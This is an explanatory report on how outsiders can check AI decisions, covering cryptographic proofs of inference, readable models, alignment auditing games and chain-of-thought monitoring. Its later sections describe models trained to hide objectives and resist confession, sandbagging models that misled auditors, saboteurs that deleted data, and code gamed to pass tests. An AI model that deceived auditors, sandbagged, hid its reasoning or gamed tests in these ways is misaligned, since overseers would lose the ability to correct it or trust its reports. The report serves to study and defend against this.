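3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate the altered copies of the application that LIME needs. It runs the model on them, computes the explanation, and returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The bank fixes its random number before it sees the applicant's, so neither can control the sum of the two numbers, and the bank can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets an explanation it likes.

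The proof has to cover the model's decision on every copy and the fitting of the explanation to those decisions. LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ πᵢ · (f(zᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

where zᵢ is one of the copies, f(zᵢ) is the model's decision on it, and πᵢ is larger for copies closer to the real applicant. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes the unimportant ones to zero. The five largest weights become the explanation.

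Proving every step of the search for w would take too long, so the bank proves only that its answer is nearly the best possible. It does this with extra numbers that set a lower limit on the total. If its w gives a total of 10.02 and the limit is 10.00, no other weights could lower the total by more than 0.02.

With 300 copies per explanation, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof on a server with 64 processors. The applicant's software needed at most 0.12 seconds to check the proof, which was at most 13 kilobytes. A bank that refuses 1,000 people a day would need up to about 25 hours on such a server for each day's letters.

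Yadav and colleagues tested very small models. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than a thousand weights, and their random forests had five or six trees. They used the census and credit datasets common in fairness research. The proof software can't handle ordinary decimals, so they rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

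### What the applicant still has to trust

ExpProof stops the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, and from adjusting LIME's settings after looking at an applicant's file. But the bank still chose the model and probably the settings before committing to them, and the proof shows only that it didn't change them afterwards. A regulator could prescribe the settings, and the proof would then show that the bank had used them, which is otherwise hard to establish while the model is secret.

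A valid proof can also come with a useless explanation. If an applicant is far from qualifying, the model may reject all 300 altered copies of his application, which leaves LIME no difference in outcomes to explain. Yadav and colleagues address this with a variant called BorderLIME, which searches outward from the applicant in several random directions until the model's decision changes, picks the closest point where it does, and runs LIME there. The average proving time rises from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes and the checking time from 0.11 to 0.30 seconds. The result is still a LIME explanation and has the weaknesses of that method.

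Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. A bank can train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, by penalizing explanations during training if they mention features it wants to hide. LIME then runs correctly on the committed model and gives a misleading result with a valid proof. To rule this out, the bank would have to prove how it trained the model. Cryptographers have worked on such proofs for some years, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the work to large language models. A proof of training could show that the bank followed a stated procedure on data it had committed to, but not that the data were a fair record of who repays loans.

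The proof also doesn't show that the inputs are true. If the bank's file on an applicant contains somebody else's debt, the bank can still prove that its model refuses a person with that debt. The applicant might spot that mistake, but he may not recognise a "neighbourhood stability rating" that the bank bought from a data supplier.

Finally, a bank could make its decisions some other way and send proofs only when the committed model gives the same result. This works only if applicants accept refusal letters without proofs. If the law required a proof with every refusal, the bank couldn't produce one for an applicant whom its committed model would have accepted.

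### Proving what a language model wrote

A bank might also use a language model to assess files or write its letters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a user can't check whether a response came from the model the company names or from a cheaper substitute. The bank's customers would face this problem too. The remedy is the same as for the loan model, but the calculation is vastly larger.

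Until recently, proving a response took too long to be practical. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) that GPT-2 had generated in less than a tenth of a second. Using more than 16 parallel threads hardly made zkGPT faster. *zkComposer* splits the calculation into pieces that the machine can prove at the same time, and uses commitments to guarantee that the numbers leaving one piece are the numbers entering the next. This made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

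*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves responses from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32.5 billion parameters, over 200 times the size of GPT-2. Proving a prompt and response totalling 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and would cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Across the lengths Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

Solberg had to change the model to make the proof possible. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests the server handles at once. The same prompt can then give different results, but a proof needs a calculation with one right answer. Sable uses a version of the model that works only with whole numbers and fixes every rounding step in advance. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3%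 of positions. The difference was smaller on task benchmarks, where scores fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the company must serve that version to its customers.

Sable covers every token of the response and the point where it stops. Otherwise, a company could cut an answer short and prove only the first part. The customer contributes to the random choices, as in ExpProof, but Solberg points out that a server could refuse requests until it gets a favorable random number. Customers would have to count refusals.

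In its current form, Sable suits open-weight models, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a random sample of the encoded weights, 153 out of about 4.2 million positions in each column of numbers. Anyone who holds half the positions can work out the rest, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal that many. A company that used Sable for a secret model would therefore eventually reveal its weights. The proofs are also large, at 134.8 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg sees them as proofs for auditors and plans a smaller, zero-knowledge version for everyone else.

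A company that keeps its model secret needs something closer to Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, which hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, Anthropic ran it on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve proves less than Sable because, by default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

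| System | Model | What it proved | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | Network with two layers of 16 units | One decision and its LIME explanation | Up to 1.5 minutes | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | A response of 64 tokens | 147.7 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters | A whole response, 4,096 tokens with its prompt | 92.5 seconds | No |
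| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One token after each of 24 passages | 223 seconds | Yes |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems for proving AI computations take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The systems ran on different hardware, so these times are only a rough guide. At these speeds, no company is likely to prove every chatbot response. But a letter refusing a loan may run to a few hundred tokens and affect someone's life for years, and the few cents needed to prove it would be a small part of what a bank spends on a loan application.

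### Why spot checks suit some kinds of cheating better than others

Companies could save money by proving only a random sample of the calculation. In a test on the small model TinyLlama in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving five randomly chosen pieces out of 45, along with the two ends of the calculation, took 22% of the time of a full proof. But if one of those 45 pieces was false, the sample had only an 11% chance of including it.

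*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system of spot checks for companies with secret models. The company runs its model as usual, with ordinary decimals, and records the intermediate results. It then proves that randomly selected parts of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding. If the company falsified half the calculation, each check would miss it half the time, and the probability that all 105 checks would miss it is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. The probability must be this small because a company can discard a failed proof and try again with new random numbers, and Song allows for about 18 billion billion attempts.

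The default settings don't protect against cheating that affects just under half the calculation or just under half the tokens. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315 and makes a proof take 6.6 times as much work. Song accepts the default limit because the system is meant to catch companies that cheat to save money, for instance by quietly using a smaller model, and that kind of cheating affects most of the calculation.

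A bank that wants to hide why it refused an applicant needs to change much less. Replacing "postcode" with "income" in a letter alters a token or two, and Song says the system doesn't try to prevent small changes to the output. Spot checks are therefore enough for a customer who wants the model he paid for, but a refused applicant needs a proof that covers every word.

He also needs to know what instructions the model received. Song's system commits the company to its hidden instructions without revealing them, so a proof could be valid for a letter even if those instructions told the model never to mention postcodes. Sable's checker needs the whole prompt and rejects a proof if any part of the prompt is hidden. Even then, the proof shows only that the model wrote the letter, and the reason in the letter may still be wrong.

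### Publishing a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that providers should stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, the provider could use it instead of the model to make the decisions. If explanations are wrong for one person in ten, nobody can tell from their explanation alone whether theirs is wrong.

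Providers usually answer that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data in tables of meaningful features, such as income and debts. Many models can be equally good, which lets a bank pick one with convenient explanations. Rudin argues that the bank could therefore probably have picked a readable one.

Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It draws on a questionnaire of more than a hundred questions, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists*, used records from a county in Florida to find a short list of rules for the same task. This is the complete model:

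- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is right in about two-thirds of cases, about as often as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018) similarly found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time on the Florida records, and that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 66.8% of the time.

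A defendant can check this model without cryptography. Suppose he is 30 and has one prior offence. The rules predict no arrest for him. If the court says the model rated him a risk, either the court used something else or its record of him is wrong. He needs only his own case to make this check, whereas applicants facing a secret model might have to pool 200,000 letters to test a single rule.

A readable model also lets people see which errors in the record matter. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire, but he couldn't show that it had changed his score because the formula was secret. With the rule list, he could have quickly worked out whether the error mattered.

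### What a readable model leaves open

The public must still trust that the provider uses the model it published. A court or bank that secretly used a different one would risk being caught whenever the two models gave different results for someone who knew the published rules. But most institutions treat a model's output as advice, and a loan officer can overrule it for reasons that aren't in the rules. Since a published scorecard explains only the score, the bank has to explain any other reasons for the decision in its letter to the applicant.

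Readable rules can also discriminate. The list for Florida doesn't mention race, but the number of prior offences on someone's record depends partly on how heavily the police patrol the area, so that number can stand in for race. Dressel and Farid found that their two-feature formula wrongly predicted new crimes more often for Black defendants than for white ones, much as COMPAS did. They could check this because they had the formula and the records. Anyone with suitable data can test a published model the same way without asking the provider, and the provider can't give them different answers from everyone else. But they can't see why the provider chose this rule list over others that were equally accurate.

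A bank might object that publishing its scorecard would help people manipulate it. Rudin replies that a good credit score should be hard to improve without becoming a better borrower, so attempts to raise it do no harm. Whether that holds depends on the features, since paying bills on time makes somebody a better borrower but moving a debt into a spouse's name before applying doesn't. Competitors could also copy a published scorecard. A bank with this worry could combine the two approaches by showing its scorecard to a regulator, committing to it, and proving to each applicant that the decision came from it. The proofs would take little computation because the model is small.

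The objection about lost accuracy is harder to settle. Rudin's evidence is strong for tables of data. For a public challenge set by the credit-scoring company FICO in 2018, her group built a readable model of loan repayment that was about as accurate as the best black boxes. But recidivism is so hard to predict that no model does well, so a simple model can easily match a complex one. Where a gap exists, even a small one matters. If a black box correctly classifies 75% of applicants and a scorecard 74%, a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year will make 1,000 more mistakes with the scorecard, including refusing some people who would have repaid. Rudin proposes that providers at least report how well a readable model does on the same task, so that outsiders can judge whether the secret model is any more accurate.

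### Can a language model be readable?

Nobody has found a short list of rules that can read a loan file and write a letter about it. Researchers have instead tried to build language models whose internal workings are easier to follow.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit is connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a model didn't need for one simple task, such as closing a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For the quotation mark task, the remaining part was small enough to draw. One unit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another registers whether it was single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

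This is a real explanation of a language model's behaviour, and a person with the weights can verify every connection. But such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The model Solberg used has 32.5 billion weights.

Another approach passes the model's information through a layer of concepts that people have named. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy close to that of ordinary models at sorting texts into categories, a task similar to what a bank would want for its loan files. In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters built on a similar principle. According to the company, it performs about as well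 as models trained on several times as much text. On this evidence, the approach loses much less performance than OpenAI's sparse models do, though Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading models.

A person can follow the calculation itself in a sparse model, while a concept layer gives her a list of labels that she has to take on trust. A concept labelled "financial stability" can also encode where an applicant lives, if that helped the model predict well in training. A bank that showed an applicant its list of concepts would be giving him another explanation he can't test, unless someone with access to the weights had checked what each concept responds to.

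## What can auditors with access to the weights find when the trainer has hidden something?

A bank whose language model marks applicants down for their postcodes might train it never to reveal this. An auditor with access to the weights can check what each concept in the model responds to. Engineers debug their own models in much the same way, but nobody has tried to hide faults from their tests.

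The auditor also can't easily learn from experience how good her methods are. If she finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or she missed something, and usually nobody can tell her which. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes this as one of two major challenges for audits of AI models. The other is the amount of human work they take.

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden trait, another team investigates the model without knowing the trait, and the first team then reveals whether the auditors were right. These games come closer than any other experiment to testing auditors against a trainer who misleads them, because the trainer has tried to keep the auditors from learning the trait. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from tools that read activations, but they were studying ordinary behaviour that nobody had hidden.

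A game is still easier for the auditors than a real dispute. The trainers hand over the model they really trained, whereas a bank in a dispute could hand over a different one unless it had published a commitment to its weights. The auditors in a game also usually know there may be something to find.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an objective that its users would not want. Companies often train models using a reward model, which scores answers in imitation of human judges. The researchers trained Haiku on invented documents that described reward models as having 52 odd preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish.

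The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences, and it began to act on the other five as well. It also acted on new preferences it read about in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model.

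| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights (but used only queries), training data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Queries only | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams solved the game by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main training dataset they received. In Team 1, one researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that was active on texts in the training data about the flaws of reward models, so this discovery needed the data as well as the weights.

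Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's replies, using words that suggested private notes about what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that existed only in the invented documents. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found one of the documents by following up a fictional person's name. Marks and colleagues think the search would have worked just as well.

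Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could have got the answer from the model, which would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked, but the team never learned of the study. It also couldn't rule out that the trainers had taught the model each odd habit separately, whereas the other teams could see that the training conversations didn't demonstrate all of them.

The three successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so the game can't fully separate the value of the two. But Team 3 succeeded using just queries and data, and Marks and colleagues later found that an auditor might not have needed the model. They used a small, publicly available search model to rank the training texts by how close they were in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. When they started instead from an example of the behaviour, such as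 a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, searching the data for similar texts usually failed, but the sparse autoencoder's features still pointed to the documents.

Four teams and one model are too few to say much about which tools work fastest. The teams also differed in size and background. One researcher in New York solved the game before most of the team in California was awake, so the organisers split that team in two and counted the researcher as Team 1. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model that anyone can practise on.

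This game was also unusually easy because the training data described the hidden objective outright. A real model might pick up an objective from thousands of texts that never mention it. The trainers chose which data the auditors saw, and they included the invented documents but left out the examples that had taught the model to resist questioning. A bank that wanted to mislead an auditor could leave out incriminating documents in the same way. The auditor would have to trust the bank to hand over everything, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the bank trained the model on the data she received.

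### Testing the tools on 56 models

Human teams are expensive, and nobody can audit the same model afresh a second time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which investigated 56 models, 16 times for each set of tools. All the models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only praise to people who work at Anthropic.

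The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents, which reported that tests had found the behaviour in the model. The researchers then gave each model either lighter or heavier training not to confess. Combining the 14 behaviours, two methods and two levels of this training produced 56 models.

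The training against confession worked. Without it, models that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues measured rates of about 1% and 2% after the heavier training.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible hidden behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

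| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

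The three most successful tools prompt the model rather than look inside it. They use prompts that a normal chat window doesn't allow, such as the beginning of a document for the model to continue. These tools were better than chat only when used with the helper, a second language model that writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all, and passes the results to the agent.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which translates the activity in a middle layer into the words it points towards. Two steering tools added a pattern to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the lighter training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations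 and received the same lighter training, the rate stayed at about 34%.

On the models with heavier training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. Even on the easiest models, white-box tools did much worse than the best black-box tool, which succeeded in 86.6% of runs.

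No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the heavier training. The tools averaged a 22.2% success rate on them, and the best tool was only 2.1 points better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of the four kinds of model most resembles what auditors will face in future. But a provider who wants to hide something would presumably choose whatever is hardest to detect, so an auditor who expects to be misled should give the most weight to the results on the hardest models.

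These results don't show that access to the weights is useless, because the agent had only one extra tool at a time and couldn't retrain the model, read its training data, or compare it with an earlier version.

The success rates may also look better than they would in a real audit, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without a penalty. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Ten guesses are useful to an engineer if she can test each one easily, but a regulator who wants to fine a bank needs to know which guess is right and be able to prove it.

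### Why evidence doesn't always lead to the answer

One of the models objects to AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. The model's answers revealed that it was hostile to AI regulation in particular.

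The autoencoder therefore gave the agent a good lead, which it confirmed by asking questions. Other tools worked even better: the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools that used the helper model. For the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. With a black-box tool that had the model write its users' messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 for another. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated such users.

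Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the answer. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason for it is that the agent didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have given the model a text to continue, it never did.

Some tools also misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. A bank's auditor could have the same problem if she pushed a model to confess and got a false admission of discrimination.

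In other cases, the agent received the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and usually missed the cheating.

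A better investigator might close part of this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help. A game at Anthropic suggests that human investigators can already improve an audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

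The researcher classified all five correctly, while the automated auditor's report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor's summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. However, the trainers hadn't taught these models to hide what they were doing, so the game shows only that the company's method can catch a saboteur that doesn't try to avoid detection.

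### Models that hide what they can do

A provider might also want to hide how capable its model is. AI companies test whether their models could help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that does worse on these tests than it could is said to be sandbagging, and it might be released with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which auditors had to pick out the sandbaggers among five models. Two sandbagged and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The trainers could unlock each sandbagger's full ability, which proved that the ability was there. One sandbagger, asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included some furniture, answered 8, but gave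 the correct answer, 11, when the trainers unlocked it.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers, but its wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes.

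One white-box method did point to Cedar. The auditors had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise activity that accompanies dishonest statements, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless behaviours in other models, such as using too many double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them. As in *AuditBench*, the auditors had useful evidence but couldn't tell it apart from misleading evidence.

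In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct answer from a test, then checked how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar improved so much that they identified it as a sandbagger. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test it was sandbagging.

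This training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it was less reliable for identifying which models were sandbagging. One harmless model also improved by 10 points on a difficult science test because the example helped it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers do this kind of training before relying on a test. They warn that a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals might resist the training better than their models did. Their evidence comes from ten models, counting those in a practice round, and one team of auditors.

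Detection also has mathematical limits. Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved in 2022 that, in some kinds of model, a trainer can plant behaviours that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights. Later theoretical work suggests, much as Taylor and colleagues do, that an auditor might be able to remove a planted behaviour without finding it.

Removing what the trainer hid is enough for a developer who wants a safe model, and it may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a model can go on sale. But it doesn't tell an applicant why a bank refused him last year. It also gives a court no evidence that the bank hid anything, because the removal procedure might have changed a harmless model in the same way.

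### Do planted traits make the tools look better than they are?

The models in these games acquired their hidden traits through short, specialised training, which may leave clues that a real model wouldn't have. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 33 models with planted traits, and the version of each from before that training, on random web text. They then subtracted the earlier version's activations from the later version's.

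The differences in activations often revealed the planted traits, even though the text had nothing to do with them. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers translated the difference in its activations into words, they got "culinary" and the Korean for "art" and "science". Another model had learned to love cats. When they scaled up the difference for that model, added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

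An AI agent that saw the results of comparing each model's activations before and after the special training, and could ask five questions, identified the general subject of that training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents could question the earlier and later versions of each model, so the advantage came from comparing activations. The details were harder to find. The first agent gave a largely complete description for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

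Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. A company that trains a model on many subjects at once might therefore leave far fewer traces for an auditor to read. This could help explain why white-box tools did best in *AuditBench* on models that had learned from documents about a single behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. Karvonen and colleagues also say it is unclear whether success with planted traits carries over to natural ones.

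Planted traits can also make the tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the training used to plant a trait can damage the model. They examined models that other researchers had trained on yes-or-no answers to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. Many had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor would learn little by chatting with such a model, but a company wouldn't sell one in that condition.

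Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models to follow the same rules with less damage. The logit lens tended to help more in recovering the rule when a model had regained more of its general ability. This suggests that the games sometimes make a tool look less useful than it is, whereas Minder's result suggests that they make white-box tools look more useful than they are.

A further test by Wang and colleagues did not show a consistent direction for the error. They trained 163 versions of a model, each to show one of three biases in medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. A white-box tool revealed more about this racial bias in versions that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in versions that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage changed what the tools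 could find.

According to Wang and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly found that results about interpretability tools depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool's success rate in one of these games applies to a bank's model. *AuditBench* is more informative than most because it tried four kinds of training, and success rates varied so much between them that a single average is of little use.

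### Which access matters most?

On the evidence so far, training data helps an auditor most. In the Anthropic game, all three teams that had it succeeded, one of them using only the data and queries. The fourth team, which didn't have it, failed after doing more work than the other three combined. But this evidence comes from one game, in which the data explicitly stated the answer. A provider can also easily doctor training data, since removing a few hundred documents from millions leaves no obvious gap.

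Comparing a model with an earlier version may be nearly as valuable, because it tells the auditor where to look, which Team 4 didn't know. Taylor and colleagues forbade their auditors to identify the public models behind the five models, because the auditors could then have compared test scores. Cedar scored lower than the public model it came from, so the comparison would have given them good reason to suspect it. One of the harmless models was a small public model that the trainers had padded to look bigger. The auditors were 95% sure it was sandbagging, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

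Tools that read activations seem to help an auditor less than the other things she can do with the weights. She can run the model on her own computers, where the bank can't see her questions or adjust the answers. She can also prompt it in unusual ways, which worked best in *AuditBench*, and retrain it, which exposed Cedar. A company could offer some of this remotely, but she would have to trust that the right model was answering her. Tools that read activations can add leads, as the autoencoder did for the model that opposed regulation, but she should test those leads before relying on them.

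Ordinary queries are the weakest form of access for finding hidden behaviour. They are often enough when the behaviour shows up in most conversations. The agent in *AuditBench*, for example, reliably found flattery by chatting. Queries work much less well when the behaviour appears only with certain people or subjects, because the auditor has to think of the right question.

How much an auditor must trust the provider also depends on where the model came from. If a bank has adapted an open-weight model, she can download the original herself and compare the two. She may not even need the exact version the bank started from, because Minder and colleagues found that the comparison still worked for the models they tested when they used the raw model from before chatbot training. An AI company that trains its own models keeps the earlier versions to itself. It could give her one that already has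 the hidden trait, and the comparison would then not reveal it.

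## When is a model's written reasoning evidence for outsiders?

A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications could show a refused applicant the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought may be better evidence than a letter written afterwards, because the model wrote it before recommending refusal and may have used it to reach that recommendation.

A chain of thought is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Safety researchers more often discuss a broader property called monitorability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability may be enough for a developer watching for sabotage, but an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused him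 needs the chain of thought to be faithful.

### Why a model may need the text

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. Suppose it has to work out an applicant's repayments on six debts at different interest rates and compare the total with his income. If this is too much to do at once, the model can write down each repayment and then use those figures to work out the total. Changing one of the figures partway through would probably change the answer. On a task like this the text is part of the calculation, and the model can't easily leave out the steps that matter.

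Developers have already caught misbehaviour by monitoring models' written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI had a monitor read the reasoning, actions and outputs of a model being trained to make software pass a set of tests. The model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its training environments, and the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to cheat the tests.

Refusing an applicant because of his postcode takes much less calculation than adding up six debts, so a model could do it without writing anything down, and then write about his debts. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses a distinction between a model's need to write its reasoning down and its tendency to do so anyway. He thinks that training against a chain of thought mostly changes the tendency. An applicant who suspects discrimination by postcode can rely only on the model's tendency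 to write its reasoning down, because the model doesn't need to write anything to discriminate in this way.

Models are also coming to need written reasoning less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture further increase this ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off a public argument about the problem in September 2026. Press reports claimed that it uses recurrent depth, which Tech Brew describes as looping the model's internal thoughts back through it instead of spelling out every step. Greenblatt, quoted in Semafor, thought Astra could apparently solve hard competition mathematics without writing anything down.

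### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question many times and record its answers, then ask again with a line suggesting one of the options. If the model switches to the suggested option, the hint caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. If the answers stay the same, the hint made no difference, and a faithful chain of thought need not mention it. Researchers can also run the test in reverse by removing a cue that was already in the prompt.

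A model's written reasoning often omits information that the model used to reach its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models that are now old, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, while DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

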